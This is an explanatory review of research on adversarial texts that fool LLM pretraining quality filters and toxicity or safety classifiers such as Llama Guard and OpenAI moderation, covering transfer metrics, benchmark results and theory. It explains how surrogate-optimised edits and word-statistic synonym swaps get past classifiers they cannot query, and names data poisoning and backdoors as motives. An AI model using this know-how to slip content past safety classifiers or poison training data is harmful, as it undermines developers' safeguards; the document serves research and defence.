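# Transfer of Adversarial Documents Between Differently Trained Text Classifiers

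## How text filters work and what an adversarial document is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or a score to a piece of writing. Developers of large language models use one kind, the quality filter, to choose which web pages a new model will train on. The filter scores every page, and the developer keeps those above a threshold. Toxicity classifiers flag abusive or harmful text, both to moderate online discussions and to clean training data. Several classifiers of both kinds are public, so an author can alter a page until one of them gives it the score the author wants. If the page also gets past a different classifier that the author could not run, the attack has transferred.

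Most training data comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. One widely used cleaned version, FineWeb, contains 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Having a large language model judge every page in a collection that size would cost far too much, so the filters are small, fast models.

### A linear model over words

The simplest common design uses fastText, a free software library for classifying text. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained the best-known example, usually called the DCLM classifier, only to tell 200,000 examples of good text from 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for chat assistants. The other half were questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each joined to its highest-voted answer.

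A fastText model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each word in its vocabulary, and the DCLM version also uses vectors for pairs of neighbouring words. To score a page, it averages the vectors and applies a single layer of weights:

score = σ( w · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n )

Here v₁ to vₙ are the vectors of the page's words and word pairs, w is the layer of weights, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each word adds a fixed amount to the sum wherever it appears, and only the word pairs carry information about order. The score measures how closely the page resembles the good examples, not whether its statements are true. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that these examples are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, with little that reads like an encyclopedia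 or a book.

This crude design beat every alternative that Li and colleagues tried. They trained small language models on differently filtered data and averaged each model's scores over 22 tests. Models trained on web text that had only been cleaned by rules and stripped of duplicates scored 27.5. Asking a language model whether each page was useful raised the score to 28.6, keeping the pages that a small language model could predict well raised it to 29.0, and fastText raised it to 30.2. The choice of good examples made a large difference. With bigger models, using the mix of instructions and answers as good examples gave 41.0, while using Wikipedia articles gave 35.7.

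### An encoder that copies a labelling model

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built the FineWeb-Edu filter using a labelling model, a large language model whose scores serve as training labels for a smaller classifier. The labelling model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rated 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, adding up points criterion by criterion. The prompt instructed it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages.

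In the small classifier, a pretrained encoder turns the text into a vector, and a linear regression turns that vector into a score. The team froze the encoder and fitted only the regression, on 410,000 of the labelled pages. They then rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept every page with a 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Three has since become the usual threshold for filters of this type.

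On the 50,000 pages held back for testing, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of kept pages that deserved keeping with the share of deserving pages that the classifier kept. Here, the labelling model's labels determine which pages deserved keeping. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) collected ratings from three people for each of 100 documents, using the same criteria. The human scores were on average 0.77 points lower than those of a Llama-family model. They had picked documents on which the classifier was easy to sway, so the gap on ordinary pages may well be smaller. Still, a filter of this kind can inherit the labelling model's mistakes and add its own.

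The encoder also limits how much text the classifier can score at once. The FineWeb-Edu classifier accepts at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) scores long texts in chunks and averages the results. Other developers cut the text off at the limit, so nothing after that point affects the score.

Pipelines often combine the two designs because fastText is much faster. For a Turkish filter, *MoganBert-TR* (2026) first trained fastText on about 6,000 documents that a language model had scored, but that model got only about 54% of the test labels right. An encoder did better on the same labels but processed fewer than 100 documents a second. *MoganBert-TR* therefore used the encoder to make about 480,000 keep-or-discard decisions and trained a new fastText model on them. The new model agreed with the encoder on 94.4% of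 unseen documents and processed about 8,880 a second.

A few filters use no labels. One, described in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025), discards pages whose mix of common and rare words is far from what is typical of the collection.

### What can differ between two filters

Two classifiers with the same design can still give different scores. The smallest difference in their training is the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In a filter like FineWeb-Edu, a new seed can change only the small layer on top, because the encoder stays frozen.

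Changing the encoder is a bigger step, and developers do not always take it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested three public filters, FineWeb-Edu and two from NVIDIA, and all three use the same encoder, a 110-million-parameter network called Snowflake-Arctic-Embed-M.

Tokenization is how a classifier splits text into units. The DCLM classifier works on whole words, while encoders usually break rare words into pieces. A misspelt word will often have no vector in a whole-word model, whereas an encoder splits it into fragments, some of which may be common in its training data. The same spelling change can therefore change two classifiers' scores by quite different amounts.

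Filters that use the same classifier can still set different thresholds. Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of pages by DCLM score, after finding that keeping 15% or 20% produced worse models. For *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI used the same classifier with a lower threshold, which about 65.6% of its web text passed.

Some developers do not use a single cutoff. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) sorts web text into quality groups and gives the better data more weight. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that tightens during training, from the top 50% of pages by educational score to the top 35%. Under such schemes, a page's score affects how much the model trains on it, not only whether it is included.

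### Where toxicity classifiers get their labels

Most toxicity classifiers are based on human judgement. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) repeats a common definition of toxicity, "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released a widely used collection of forum comments with tags such as "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "identity hate". Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained two fastText filters on it for *Dolma*, an open training corpus. The "NSFW" filter was trained with every comment tagged "obscene" as a positive example, while the "hate" filter was trained with comments that had only that tag as harmless examples. The two filters are therefore meant to disagree about those comments, even though they were trained on the same human labels.

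Jigsaw also runs Perspective, a free online service that scores comments for toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. Its engineering lead told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to check their models' output and to cut harmful training data (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023). The model is proprietary, so outsiders can send it text but cannot inspect it. The service shuts down after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

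Labels can also come from a written policy that human annotators or a labelling model apply. For *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), three annotators used written definitions to sort 25,000 web pages into high, medium and low quality. Under these definitions, any page with toxic content was low quality, however well written it was. The language-model filter that Li and colleagues tested used a prompt with a short list of questions, including whether the text was free of harmful content, and took the probability of a "yes" as the score. The policy determines what the classifier will flag, so two companies with different policies will get different classifiers from the same comments.

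### Who reuses a public filter and who trains one

Much of the field reuses other groups' filters. Some developers run someone else's classifier, as the Allen Institute did for OLMo 2. Others take a dataset that has already been filtered, and so inherit the filter's decisions without having to run it. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) took about 4.28 trillion tokens from Nemotron-CC, a web corpus that NVIDIA had scored with its own classifiers, and *EngGPT2* (2026) used FineWeb-Edu unchanged.

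Some new filters reuse parts of earlier ones. The German filter in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies FineWeb-Edu's public prompt with a different Llama model and keeps the same threshold of 3. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) built filters for more than 100 languages by translating pages into English, scoring the translations with the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, and using those scores as training labels.

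By the time of *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute had trained its own fastText filter. For good examples, it used the same two sources as DCLM, OpenHermes and "Explain Like I'm Five", and added two collections of chat conversations. The institute then published the filter.

*GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM training corpus that combines both approaches. IBM ran the public DCLM classifier alongside its own fastText classifier, which it trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories. A page needs a high enough score from only one of the two, and must then also pass either a readability check or a check for an odd ratio of tokens to characters. This matters for security because a page that fools the public classifier passes the quality test even if IBM's own classifier gives it a low score.

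The French project Gaperon went further towards independence by training its own filter. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) wanted to select for good writing rather than educational value. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct label 500,000 English and French pages as low, medium or high quality, then trained an encoder on the labels, with an F1 score of about 75%. For English, they kept the highest-scoring tenth of all the documents, about 651 billion tokens. They also trained on FineWeb-Edu, which had done equally well in their tests, so an English web page could enter Gaperon's training data through either their own classifier or the public one used to build FineWeb-Edu.

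Developers that build their own filters sometimes publish them. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) lists the downloadable classifiers used in its experiments, including IBM's. The experiments also show that filters meant to measure "quality" can rank documents differently. Most of the general-purpose classifiers ranked documents in broadly similar ways, but the DCLM classifier agreed weakly with most of the others, and its correlation with NVIDIA's quality score was −0.46. Language probably explains part of the disagreement, because the pages were in many languages and the DCLM classifier, which was built on English text, gave non-English sites far higher scores than English ones.

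### Adversarial documents, surrogates and targets

An adversarial document is a text that someone has deliberately changed so that a classifier misclassifies it, while its meaning to a reader stays the same. For example, if a filter rejects a page of thin advertising copy, the writer might reword the page until its score crosses the threshold, even though a reader would still recognize it as thin advertising copy.

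An adversarial document exploits a gap between a filter's criterion and the classifier trained to apply it, so harmful text that meets the criterion is not adversarial. A quality filter may give a high score to a fluent, well-organised article full of false medical advice, and this is not an error by the filter's own standard, because nobody trained it to check facts or detect harm. For this reason, *Data, Data Everywhere* included toxicity in its quality definitions, but most public quality filters have no such rule. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that language models trained on quality-filtered data produced more toxic text than those trained on the full data. In a milder case, Godey and colleagues found that quality filters give very high scores to web pages that contain leaked exam questions from AI benchmarks, which developers would rather leave out, although no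 one had disguised those pages. Catching such text requires a filter with a different criterion.

It is not always clear whether a document is adversarial. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote whole pages in the style of Wikipedia. This kept the information the same but may have made the pages clearer, so it is debatable how much of the increase in score is justified.

An outsider might want a page in a training corpus because it can influence the trained model's output about a company, a person or a political cause. A more serious motive is poisoning, which includes planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase triggers.

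An outside author works with two classifiers. The author optimizes the text against the surrogate classifier, which is usually public and can be queried as often as needed. The target classifier later scores the text inside a developer's pipeline, where the author cannot run it. Often the author does not know the target's design, labels or threshold, and never learns whether the page passed. One of GneissWeb's two targets was the public DCLM classifier, so an author who had chosen it as a surrogate would have been optimizing directly against that target.

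## What counts as transfer and how it is measured

Researchers who have both the surrogate and the target classifier can measure transfer by running the same texts through each and counting the misclassifications. The result depends on which texts they count, and papers on transfer differ in this choice.

### The transfer rate

Among the texts that fool the surrogate, the transfer rate is the share that also fool the target. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) define it as a conditional probability in *LOTOS*, a paper on ensembles of image classifiers. For a filter that either passes or blocks a text, their definition becomes:

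transfer rate = P( T(x′) = pass | S(x) = block, T(x) = block, S(x′) = pass )

Here x is a text that the filter should block, x′ is its changed version, S is the surrogate and T is the target. The vertical bar means "given that". A text counts only if both classifiers block the original and the surrogate passes the changed version. The rate is the fraction of those texts whose changed version the target also passes. For a quality filter, "block" means a score below the threshold.

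Some earlier work instead used the joint probability that all of these things happen together. Suppose two classifiers both block 1,000 texts, and an attack gets 400 of them past the surrogate and 100 of those past the target. The conditional rate is 25% and the joint rate is 10%. A weaker attack gets 200 past the surrogate and 50 of those past the target. The joint rate falls to 5%, but the conditional rate is still 25% because a text that fools the surrogate is just as likely to fool the target. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prefer the conditional rate because the joint rate also depends on the accuracy of both classifiers and the strength of the attack. The joint rate suits a developer who wants to know how many bad pages will get through in total.

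Many published figures use a looser measure than either. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) lists the "fooling rate", the percentage of images that the target misclassifies. An early study of image classifiers, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), reported both a transfer rate for the images that had fooled the source model and an error rate for all 1,000 candidate images. The two rates followed the same pattern, so the choice of which images to count made little difference. That choice matters more when the targets differ a lot in accuracy, so *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only the fake images that the target classified as fake before the attack, though it does not require the altered image to have fooled the source model.

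### The base transfer rate

If half of the texts that fool a surrogate also fool the target, the two classifiers may be very similar, or almost any attack might fool the target. To distinguish these cases, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, trained each target twice with the same settings but different random seeds. They attacked one copy and tested the resulting texts on the other. The share that also fooled the second copy is the base transfer rate. Their 63 models classified film reviews or news stories. For each dataset, they attacked 1,000 test texts and measured transfer on 500 of those that fooled the source model.

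The raw transfer rate can mislead because some classifiers are easier to fool than others. In one example, classifier A has a base transfer rate of 90% and classifier B one of 60%, meaning that texts optimized against each classifier's own twin fool it that often. Texts optimized against a third classifier, C, fool A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time. The raw rate is higher for A, but it is 20 points below A's base rate, while the rate for B is only 10 points below B's. Relative to the base rates, attacks on C therefore transfer better to B.

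The 70% figure matters to a developer who runs classifier A, but someone who wants to know how much protection a different design gives needs the gap between the transfer rate and the base rate.

The base rate is a point of comparison, and transfer rates can exceed it. Yuan and colleagues found that texts optimized against several models at once transferred to some targets better than texts optimized against a copy of the target trained from a different random seed. Measuring a base rate requires retraining the target, so outsiders cannot do it for a closed service such as Perspective.

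### The unmodified pass rate

A target also makes mistakes on unmodified texts. The unmodified pass rate is the share of the original texts that the target let through. The table below shows the target's decisions in an invented case of 1,000 toxic comments, where the surrogate blocked all the originals and passed all the changed versions.

| | Target passes the changed version | Target blocks the changed version | Total |
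|---|---|---|---|
| Target passed the original | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Target blocked the original | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The raw success rate is 34%, but 20% of the comments had passed the target before they were changed. The difference, 14 points, is not the transfer rate. The target had blocked 800 of the original comments, and the changes got 160 of those through, so the transfer rate is 20%. The difference is lower mainly because it is a share of all 1,000 comments, not of the 800 that were blocked. It also hides 20 comments that the target missed in their original form but caught after the changes, which can only be found by comparing the results for each comment.

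A transfer rate can be misleading without the unmodified pass rate. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) attacked toxicity classifiers built on the encoders BERT and RoBERTa, then ran the altered texts through Llama Guard 2, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety classifier. They counted a transfer only if Llama Guard 2 had judged the original correctly. On comments from the Jigsaw collection, the transfer rate was between 1.8% and 3.1%, which looks like near immunity. But Llama Guard 2 had caught only about 6.5% of the original toxic comments, because its safety policy does not cover ordinary rudeness. Its unmodified pass rate on toxic comments was therefore above 90%, so attackers would have had little reason to alter them.

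In the same experiment, the attack made toxic texts look harmless and harmless texts look toxic. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the transfer rate was 8.3% to 14.6% overall, but 30.8% to 42.2% on the toxic statements alone. Only the second range matters to someone trying to get toxic text past a filter, and the overall rate obscures it by averaging both directions.

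### Shared errors, universal phrases and changed labels

Two classifiers trained on similar comments will often miss the same ones, such as a sarcastic insult with no rude words. If a researcher makes useless edits to every toxic comment in a collection, the comments that both classifiers already missed will still pass and look like successful transfers. Starting only from texts that the surrogate caught removes these shared errors but leaves in texts that only the target misses, so the formula also requires that the target blocked the original.

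Transfer, in which one text fools several classifiers, is also different from universality, in which one phrase or substitution works on many texts. A universal phrase may work on thousands of texts but fool only the classifier it was optimized against. Some edits have both properties. Yuan and colleagues derived general word-replacement rules from texts that fooled a group of models, and some new texts edited with these rules fooled all 63 models. Meade, Patel and Reddy later tested 13 open language models and found that phrases optimized on some models transferred inconsistently to others (*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, 2024).

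An edit that changes what a text means can look like perfect transfer. If an attack on a sentiment classifier replaces "awful" with "awesome", the classifier is right to change its prediction, and every other competent classifier will change its prediction too. Researchers guard against this by checking label validity, the share of changed texts whose original label is still correct.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, argue that only people can judge whether an altered text keeps its meaning. They asked crowd workers to read short Yelp reviews altered by three attack methods, with 50 reviews for each method at each of two attack strengths. The workers' reading matched the original sentiment 86% of the time on unaltered reviews. At the higher attack strength, it matched 69% of the time for TextFooler, 57% for HotFlip and 33% for TYC. Xu and colleagues then tested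 the altered reviews on a separate BERT-based classifier. TYC fooled it most often and TextFooler least often, the reverse of their order for keeping the meaning.

Xu and colleagues explain TextFooler's weak transfer differently. TextFooler changes as few words as possible and stops as soon as the text crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, so a classifier with a slightly different boundary is unlikely to make the same mistake. Both explanations are probably true, in which case some of TYC's apparent transfer came from reviews whose sentiment had changed.

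### A worked example: TaeBench

*TaeBench* is a large collection of toxic texts that a surrogate classified as harmless. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) trained three surrogate classifiers. Two were small DistilBERT encoders trained on Jigsaw comments, one with a single toxic-or-not label and the other with Jigsaw's separate tags. The third was a version of BERT trained on tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, merely offensive language or neither. The team ran 25 attack recipes, which altered characters, words or both, against these surrogates. Each attack started with a toxic text that the surrogate had classified correctly, and it succeeded if the surrogate classified the altered text as harmless.

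This produced 936,742 texts, and quality control removed most of them. Deleting exact duplicates left 475,248. A grammar checker cut the number to 425,048, and a classifier for natural-sounding English cut it to 401,782. The last step kept only the texts that both a language model, Mistral 7B, and a separate toxicity classifier labeled toxic, which left 264,672, 28% of the original.

Annotators judged a random sample of 200 texts at each stage. Three people read each text, and a fourth settled disagreements. They found 88.5% of the raw texts toxic, compared with 94.2% after filtering, and the share that read naturally rose from 79.6% to 86.0%. In one raw text that was no longer toxic, an attack had changed a complaint about "incompetent idiots" into one about "capable geeks", so a classifier would be correct to let it through.

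The last filter discarded about 137,000 texts, a loss that the validity figures do not reflect. Applying the annotators' percentages to the totals before and after filtering suggests that roughly three quarters of these texts were toxic. The estimate is rough because it rests on samples of 200, but most of the discarded texts were very likely valid. At least one of the two automatic judges had missed each valid text, so these were probably among the best disguised. The cleaned set therefore has a higher share of valid texts, but it is probably also easier for a target classifier to catch.

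Zhu and colleagues then tested the cleaned texts on four targets: Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier; Llama Guard, the predecessor of Llama Guard 2; OpenAI's moderation service; and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that here used GPT-3.5 as its judge. For three of the targets, they also reported the miss rate on the unmodified toxic texts, meaning the share that the target classified as harmless.

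| Target | Jigsaw, unmodified | Jigsaw, adversarial | Tweets, unmodified | Tweets, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.14% | 36.20% | 17.84% | 36.13% |
| Llama Guard | 43.83% | 77.22% | 26.78% | 67.37% |
| OpenAI moderation | 24.10% | 21.68% | 24.86% | 36.41% |
| NeMo Guardrails | not reported | 8.94% | not reported | 7.31% |

The pairs are not before-and-after comparisons, because the two sets do not match text by text. The unmodified set holds all the toxic comments in the test data. The adversarial set comes only from comments that a surrogate had flagged as toxic, so it leaves out many of the hard ones. It also includes many slightly different versions of some comments, because 25 recipes can be applied to the same comment, and comments that are easier to disguise will have more versions.

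Detoxify's miss rate on Jigsaw roughly quadrupled. If the two sets had contained the same comments, the transfer rate among the comments that Detoxify originally caught would be between 30% and 40%, depending on how many of the comments it originally missed still got through. The attacked comments probably had a pass rate below 9.14% before modification, because the attacks skipped comments that were hard for the surrogates, and many of those are probably hard for Detoxify too. The measured rise therefore probably understates the effect of the attacks. Invalid labels inflate it, because about 6% of the adversarial texts were not toxic. Neither correction is big enough to explain a rise of 27 points, so this is good evidence that the attacks transferred.

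Llama Guard missed 77.22% of the altered comments, but it had already missed 43.83% of the untouched ones, so more than half of the 77.22% could come from comments it would have missed without any changes. The increase of about 33 points was still larger than Detoxify's. If the altered and untouched sets contain the same comments, at least 59% of the comments Llama Guard had caught got past it after the change. The increase on tweets was larger still, at about 41 points.

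OpenAI's service seems to have caught adversarial comments slightly more often than unmodified ones, but the attacks may still have transferred. The adversarial set kept only comments that two other classifiers recognized as toxic, whereas the unmodified set included every comment that Jigsaw's annotators had tagged, including mild ones that OpenAI's policy may not cover. This filtering can lower the miss rate even when the edits raise it. Even if the sets had matched, a fall in the miss rate from 24.10% to 21.68% would be compatible with a transfer rate between zero and about 29%, since newly caught comments could offset newly missed ones. On tweets, the same service's miss rate rose by more than 11 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues write that miss rates increase from the unmodified texts to the adversarial ones, which holds for five of the six pairs.

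NeMo Guardrails had the lowest miss rates, but without a figure for unmodified texts, the attacks' contribution is unknown. Label validity matters most for these low rates. If about 6% of the adversarial texts were actually harmless, a judge that classified every text correctly would still have a measured miss rate of about 6%, so most of the 8.94% could be correct verdicts.

There is no base transfer rate for any of the four, so the table doesn't show whether Llama Guard fared worse than Detoxify because it is more similar to the surrogates or because it is easier to fool in general.

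### The target's threshold

Zhu and colleagues also give no decision thresholds for the targets, and changing the threshold alone can change the miss rate a lot. In *AI Security Literacy* (2026), raising a toxicity classifier's threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of prompts labelled toxic from 35.6% to 12.4%. The same change to a scam message classifier increased missed scams from 18 to 36 and cut false alarms from 15 to 2. If one laboratory tested transfer to that scam classifier at 0.3 and another at 0.7, they could report very different success rates for the same attack.

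Miss rates therefore need to be reported with false alarm rates. Zhu and colleagues also ran their attacks in reverse, altering harmless texts until a surrogate flagged them. NeMo Guardrails, which had missed few of the toxic Jigsaw texts, wrongly flagged 60.30% of the altered harmless ones. Llama Guard, which had missed the most, wrongly flagged 3.49%. This difference may partly reflect how readily each system flags any text. That cannot fully explain the results, because Detoxify did badly on both measures, missing 36.20% of the toxic texts and wrongly flagging 81.27% of the harmless ones. The harmless set was small, with 1,575 texts from Jigsaw and only 126 from tweets.

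For quality filters, the threshold can matter as much as the classifier. The OLMo 2 data pipeline used the DCLM classifier with a far looser threshold than the original DCLM pipeline did, and most of its web text passed. A page edited to score just above the looser threshold could fall far short of the stricter one, so the transfer rate from the looser filter to the stricter one would be low even though the classifier is identical. In the other direction, every page that passed the stricter filter would also pass the looser one, but so would most ordinary pages. A transfer test is easier to interpret if it reports results at several thresholds, or sets each target's threshold so that all targets wrongly flag the same share of ordinary text.

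## Why a text that fools one classifier can fool another

Two separately trained classifiers can make the same mistake for several reasons. Their boundaries between accepted and rejected text may be similar. They may have learned the same associations between words and labels from the same training data. Or all good classifiers may end up responding to much the same traits of accepted text. These explanations overlap, and several can hold for the same text. Transfer can fail when an author fits a text so closely to the quirks of one surrogate that it fools no other classifier. Most of the theory comes from research on image classifiers, where an attack shifts pixel values slightly, so it applies only partly to text.

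### Similar decision boundaries

If two classifiers gave every text the same score, any text that fooled one would fool the other, however differently they worked inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two networks compute the same function but store information differently, any change to the input harms both equally. A change made directly to one network's internal numbers usually does not transfer, because the same numbers mean something else in the other network.

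In one experiment, researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Images altered to fool some of the copies fooled the rest about as often, or slightly less often, while tampering with the internal numbers had little effect on the others. Someone writing a web page can change only the text, so their attack is the kind that can transfer.

Real filters give different scores, so what matters is how far two of them can differ before an attack stops transferring. Linear filters make this easy to calculate. A linear filter describes a text by a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Take a public filter and a private one whose weights, seen as arrows, both have length 1. Both give a text a score of −1.0, and both accept any score above 0. The author can see only the public filter, and the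 shortest edit that gets past it moves the text in the direction of its weights. An edit of length L adds L to the public score. What it adds to the private score depends on the angle θ between the two arrows:

private score = −1.0 + L · cos θ

The cosine is 1 if the two filters weigh everything in the same proportions and 0 if their weights have nothing in common.

| Edit length | Public score | Private score, cosine 0.9 | Private score, cosine 0.5 |
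|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +0.2 | +0.08 | −0.4 |
| 2.0 | +1.0 | +0.8 | 0.0 |

The shorter edit moves the text slightly past the public filter's threshold. It also works against a closely aligned private filter, but it falls well short when the cosine is 0.5. The longer edit brings the text exactly to the threshold of that poorly aligned filter, and any longer edit passes. An author can therefore make up for poor alignment by overshooting the public filter's threshold. The edit has to be longer than 1/cos θ, so an edit of 1.2 works against any filter whose cosine with the public one is above 0.83. At a cosine of 0 no edit of this kind helps, and at a negative cosine every such edit lowers the private score.

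Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the general version. They treated each classifier as roughly linear near the text and used its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the classifier's error fastest. When an attack follows the surrogate's gradient, the target's error grows by:

increase ≈ ε · cos θ · ‖g‖

Here ε is the size of the edit, θ is the angle between the two classifiers' gradients, and ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient. A target with a larger ‖g‖ is easier to fool, even with a poorly aligned surrogate, because its score changes more for the same edit. If the private filter's weights had length 2 and the text started at −1.0, an edit of 1.2 at a cosine of 0.5 would raise the private score to +0.2, and the text would pass.

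They tested this on handwritten digits and on Android malware. The malware test is closer to text because it describes each app by thousands of yes-or-no features, much as a word-based filter describes a page by the words it contains. The attacker could only add features, so as not to break the malware. In both tests, alignment between the gradients correlated with how well an attack on the surrogate worked compared with a direct attack on the target. Simpler, smoother surrogates also gave better transfer than complex ones. On the digits, this held even when the surrogate had only a fifth of the training data, so an attacker may need little more than a small sample of similar data. The comparison of simple and complex models is valid only within one type of classifier, so it does not show that a fastText filter makes a better surrogate than an encoder.

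Newer theory puts limits on transfer in both directions. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) builds on a 2021 result by Yang and colleagues that caps how well a small perturbation can transfer. The cap is lower when the two models' gradients are less similar, when the gradients are small and when the models are smooth. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) gives a guaranteed minimum for attacks that push an image towards a chosen class:

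T ≥ 1 − 2κ / γ²

T is the share of possible target models that the attack fools, γ is the margin by which the attack succeeds in the ideal case, and κ is the largest average discrepancy the theory allows for the targets. With κ at 0.05, a margin of 0.5 guarantees transfer to at least 60% of targets, and a margin of 1 guarantees at least 90%. At a margin of 0.3 the bound is negative, so it guarantees no transfer. The bound agrees with the linear example that a larger margin helps transfer. It also fits Xu and colleagues' explanation of TextFooler's weak transfer.

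A larger margin does not always help in practice. In the experiment with ten image classifiers, Gupta and colleagues found that larger perturbations strengthened the attack on the source models but did not improve transfer. One possible reason is that a neural network is roughly linear only over short distances, so a long step along the surrogate's gradient may reach inputs on which the two networks no longer agree.

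The main problem with applying the formula to text is that it requires both classifiers to use the same input features, as Demontis and colleagues acknowledge. Two fastText filters nearly meet this condition, because an auditor could reduce each one to a list with one weight per word and compare the lists. An encoder can't be reduced to such a list, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. The encoder also splits text into word pieces, which don't match a fastText model's whole words. In addition, an author can make only word changes that keep the text's meaning. Two filters could therefore have very different weights overall but similar weights for the few words the author can change, or similar weights overall but very different weights for those words.

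Alignment also describes transfer more than it explains it, because it doesn't account for why separately trained filters would end up with similar weights.

### Word-label associations in shared training data

One explanation is that the classifiers were trained on similar data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, even one a person would think irrelevant. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and non-robust if a small change to the input can reverse that correlation. Because these features are in the data, classifiers trained on the same kind of data tend to learn the same ones, and a change that reverses them will fool all the classifiers that use them.

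"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a classifier trained only on images whose labels all look wrong to a person. Each image was an ordinary photograph from one of ten categories, altered imperceptibly until a standard classifier put it in a wrong category, then labelled with that category. When the wrong categories were chosen at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of normal test images right, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and about 10% for guessing. When every image from one category got the same wrong label, so that relying on the visible content would lead to wrong answers, accuracy was 43.7%. The imperceptible changes must have contained real information about the categories.

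The team then trained five network architectures on the second of these sets. When the same architectures were given ordinary training instead, those that had learned most from this set were also fooled most often by images altered to fool the original classifier. We would expect this if the classifiers share fragile features, although five architectures is a small sample.

In text, the obvious fragile feature is a word that happens to appear mostly under one label. Suppose a collection of film reviews has equal numbers of good and bad ones, and "gripping" appears in 40 good reviews and 10 bad ones, while "engrossing" appears in 15 good ones and 35 bad ones. The words mean nearly the same thing, but a classifier trained on this collection will treat "gripping" as praise and "engrossing" as criticism. Any other classifier trained on it will probably do the same.

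If these associations were the main cause of transfer, an attacker would hardly need a surrogate, because the training data would be enough. Yuan and colleagues tested this directly. For each word and label they calculated pointwise mutual information, a measure of how closely the two go together:

PMI(w, z) = p(w, z) / ( p(w) · p(z) )

The top line is how often word w and label z occur together, and the bottom line is how often they would by chance. In the invented collection, "gripping" scores 1.6 with good reviews and "engrossing" scores 0.6. Yuan and colleagues ranked possible synonym swaps by how much each one weakened the link to the correct label and strengthened the link to a wrong one. They then applied the highest-ranked swaps to new texts without using a classifier, changing up to 30% of the words.

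They also derived a second set of rules from six models. For each possible swap, they calculated the average shift in the six models' combined scores across the training texts. These rules are based on the behavior of trained models as well as word counts, but applying them doesn't require access to the target either. The table shows the share of texts on which each method fooled the target, first averaged over all 63 models and then for three representative ones. An LSTM processes a text in sequence, a CNN processes short runs of words, and BERT is a pretrained encoder.

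| Target | News, word statistics | News, six-model rules | Film reviews, word statistics | Film reviews, six-model rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 models | 39.6% | 69.0% | 79.0% | 87.7% |
| LSTM | 45.1% | 75.9% | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| CNN | 39.7% | 75.1% | 84.3% | 89.1% |
| BERT | 19.7% | 33.0% | 45.1% | 58.3% |

On film reviews, word counts alone did almost as well as the six models. This strongly supports the data explanation, at least for older models and a task in which a few words often determine the label. On news stories, the counts did a little over half as well. Yuan and colleagues think the six-model rules do better because a model's scores also reflect a word's context and the tendencies of neural networks. On news, those rules matched an established attack that queried the target about 176 times per text and succeeded 69.1% of the time.

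The 63 targets include the six source models, which slightly inflates the average success rate of the six-model rules. Even if the rules had fooled all six on every text, the average over the other 57 would still be about 66% on news and 86% on film reviews. Yuan and colleagues also repeated the procedure on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested the resulting rules on three models not used to find them. The rules fooled these models on 68.4% to 73.8% of the texts, about the same as TextFooler, which needed about 24 queries per text.

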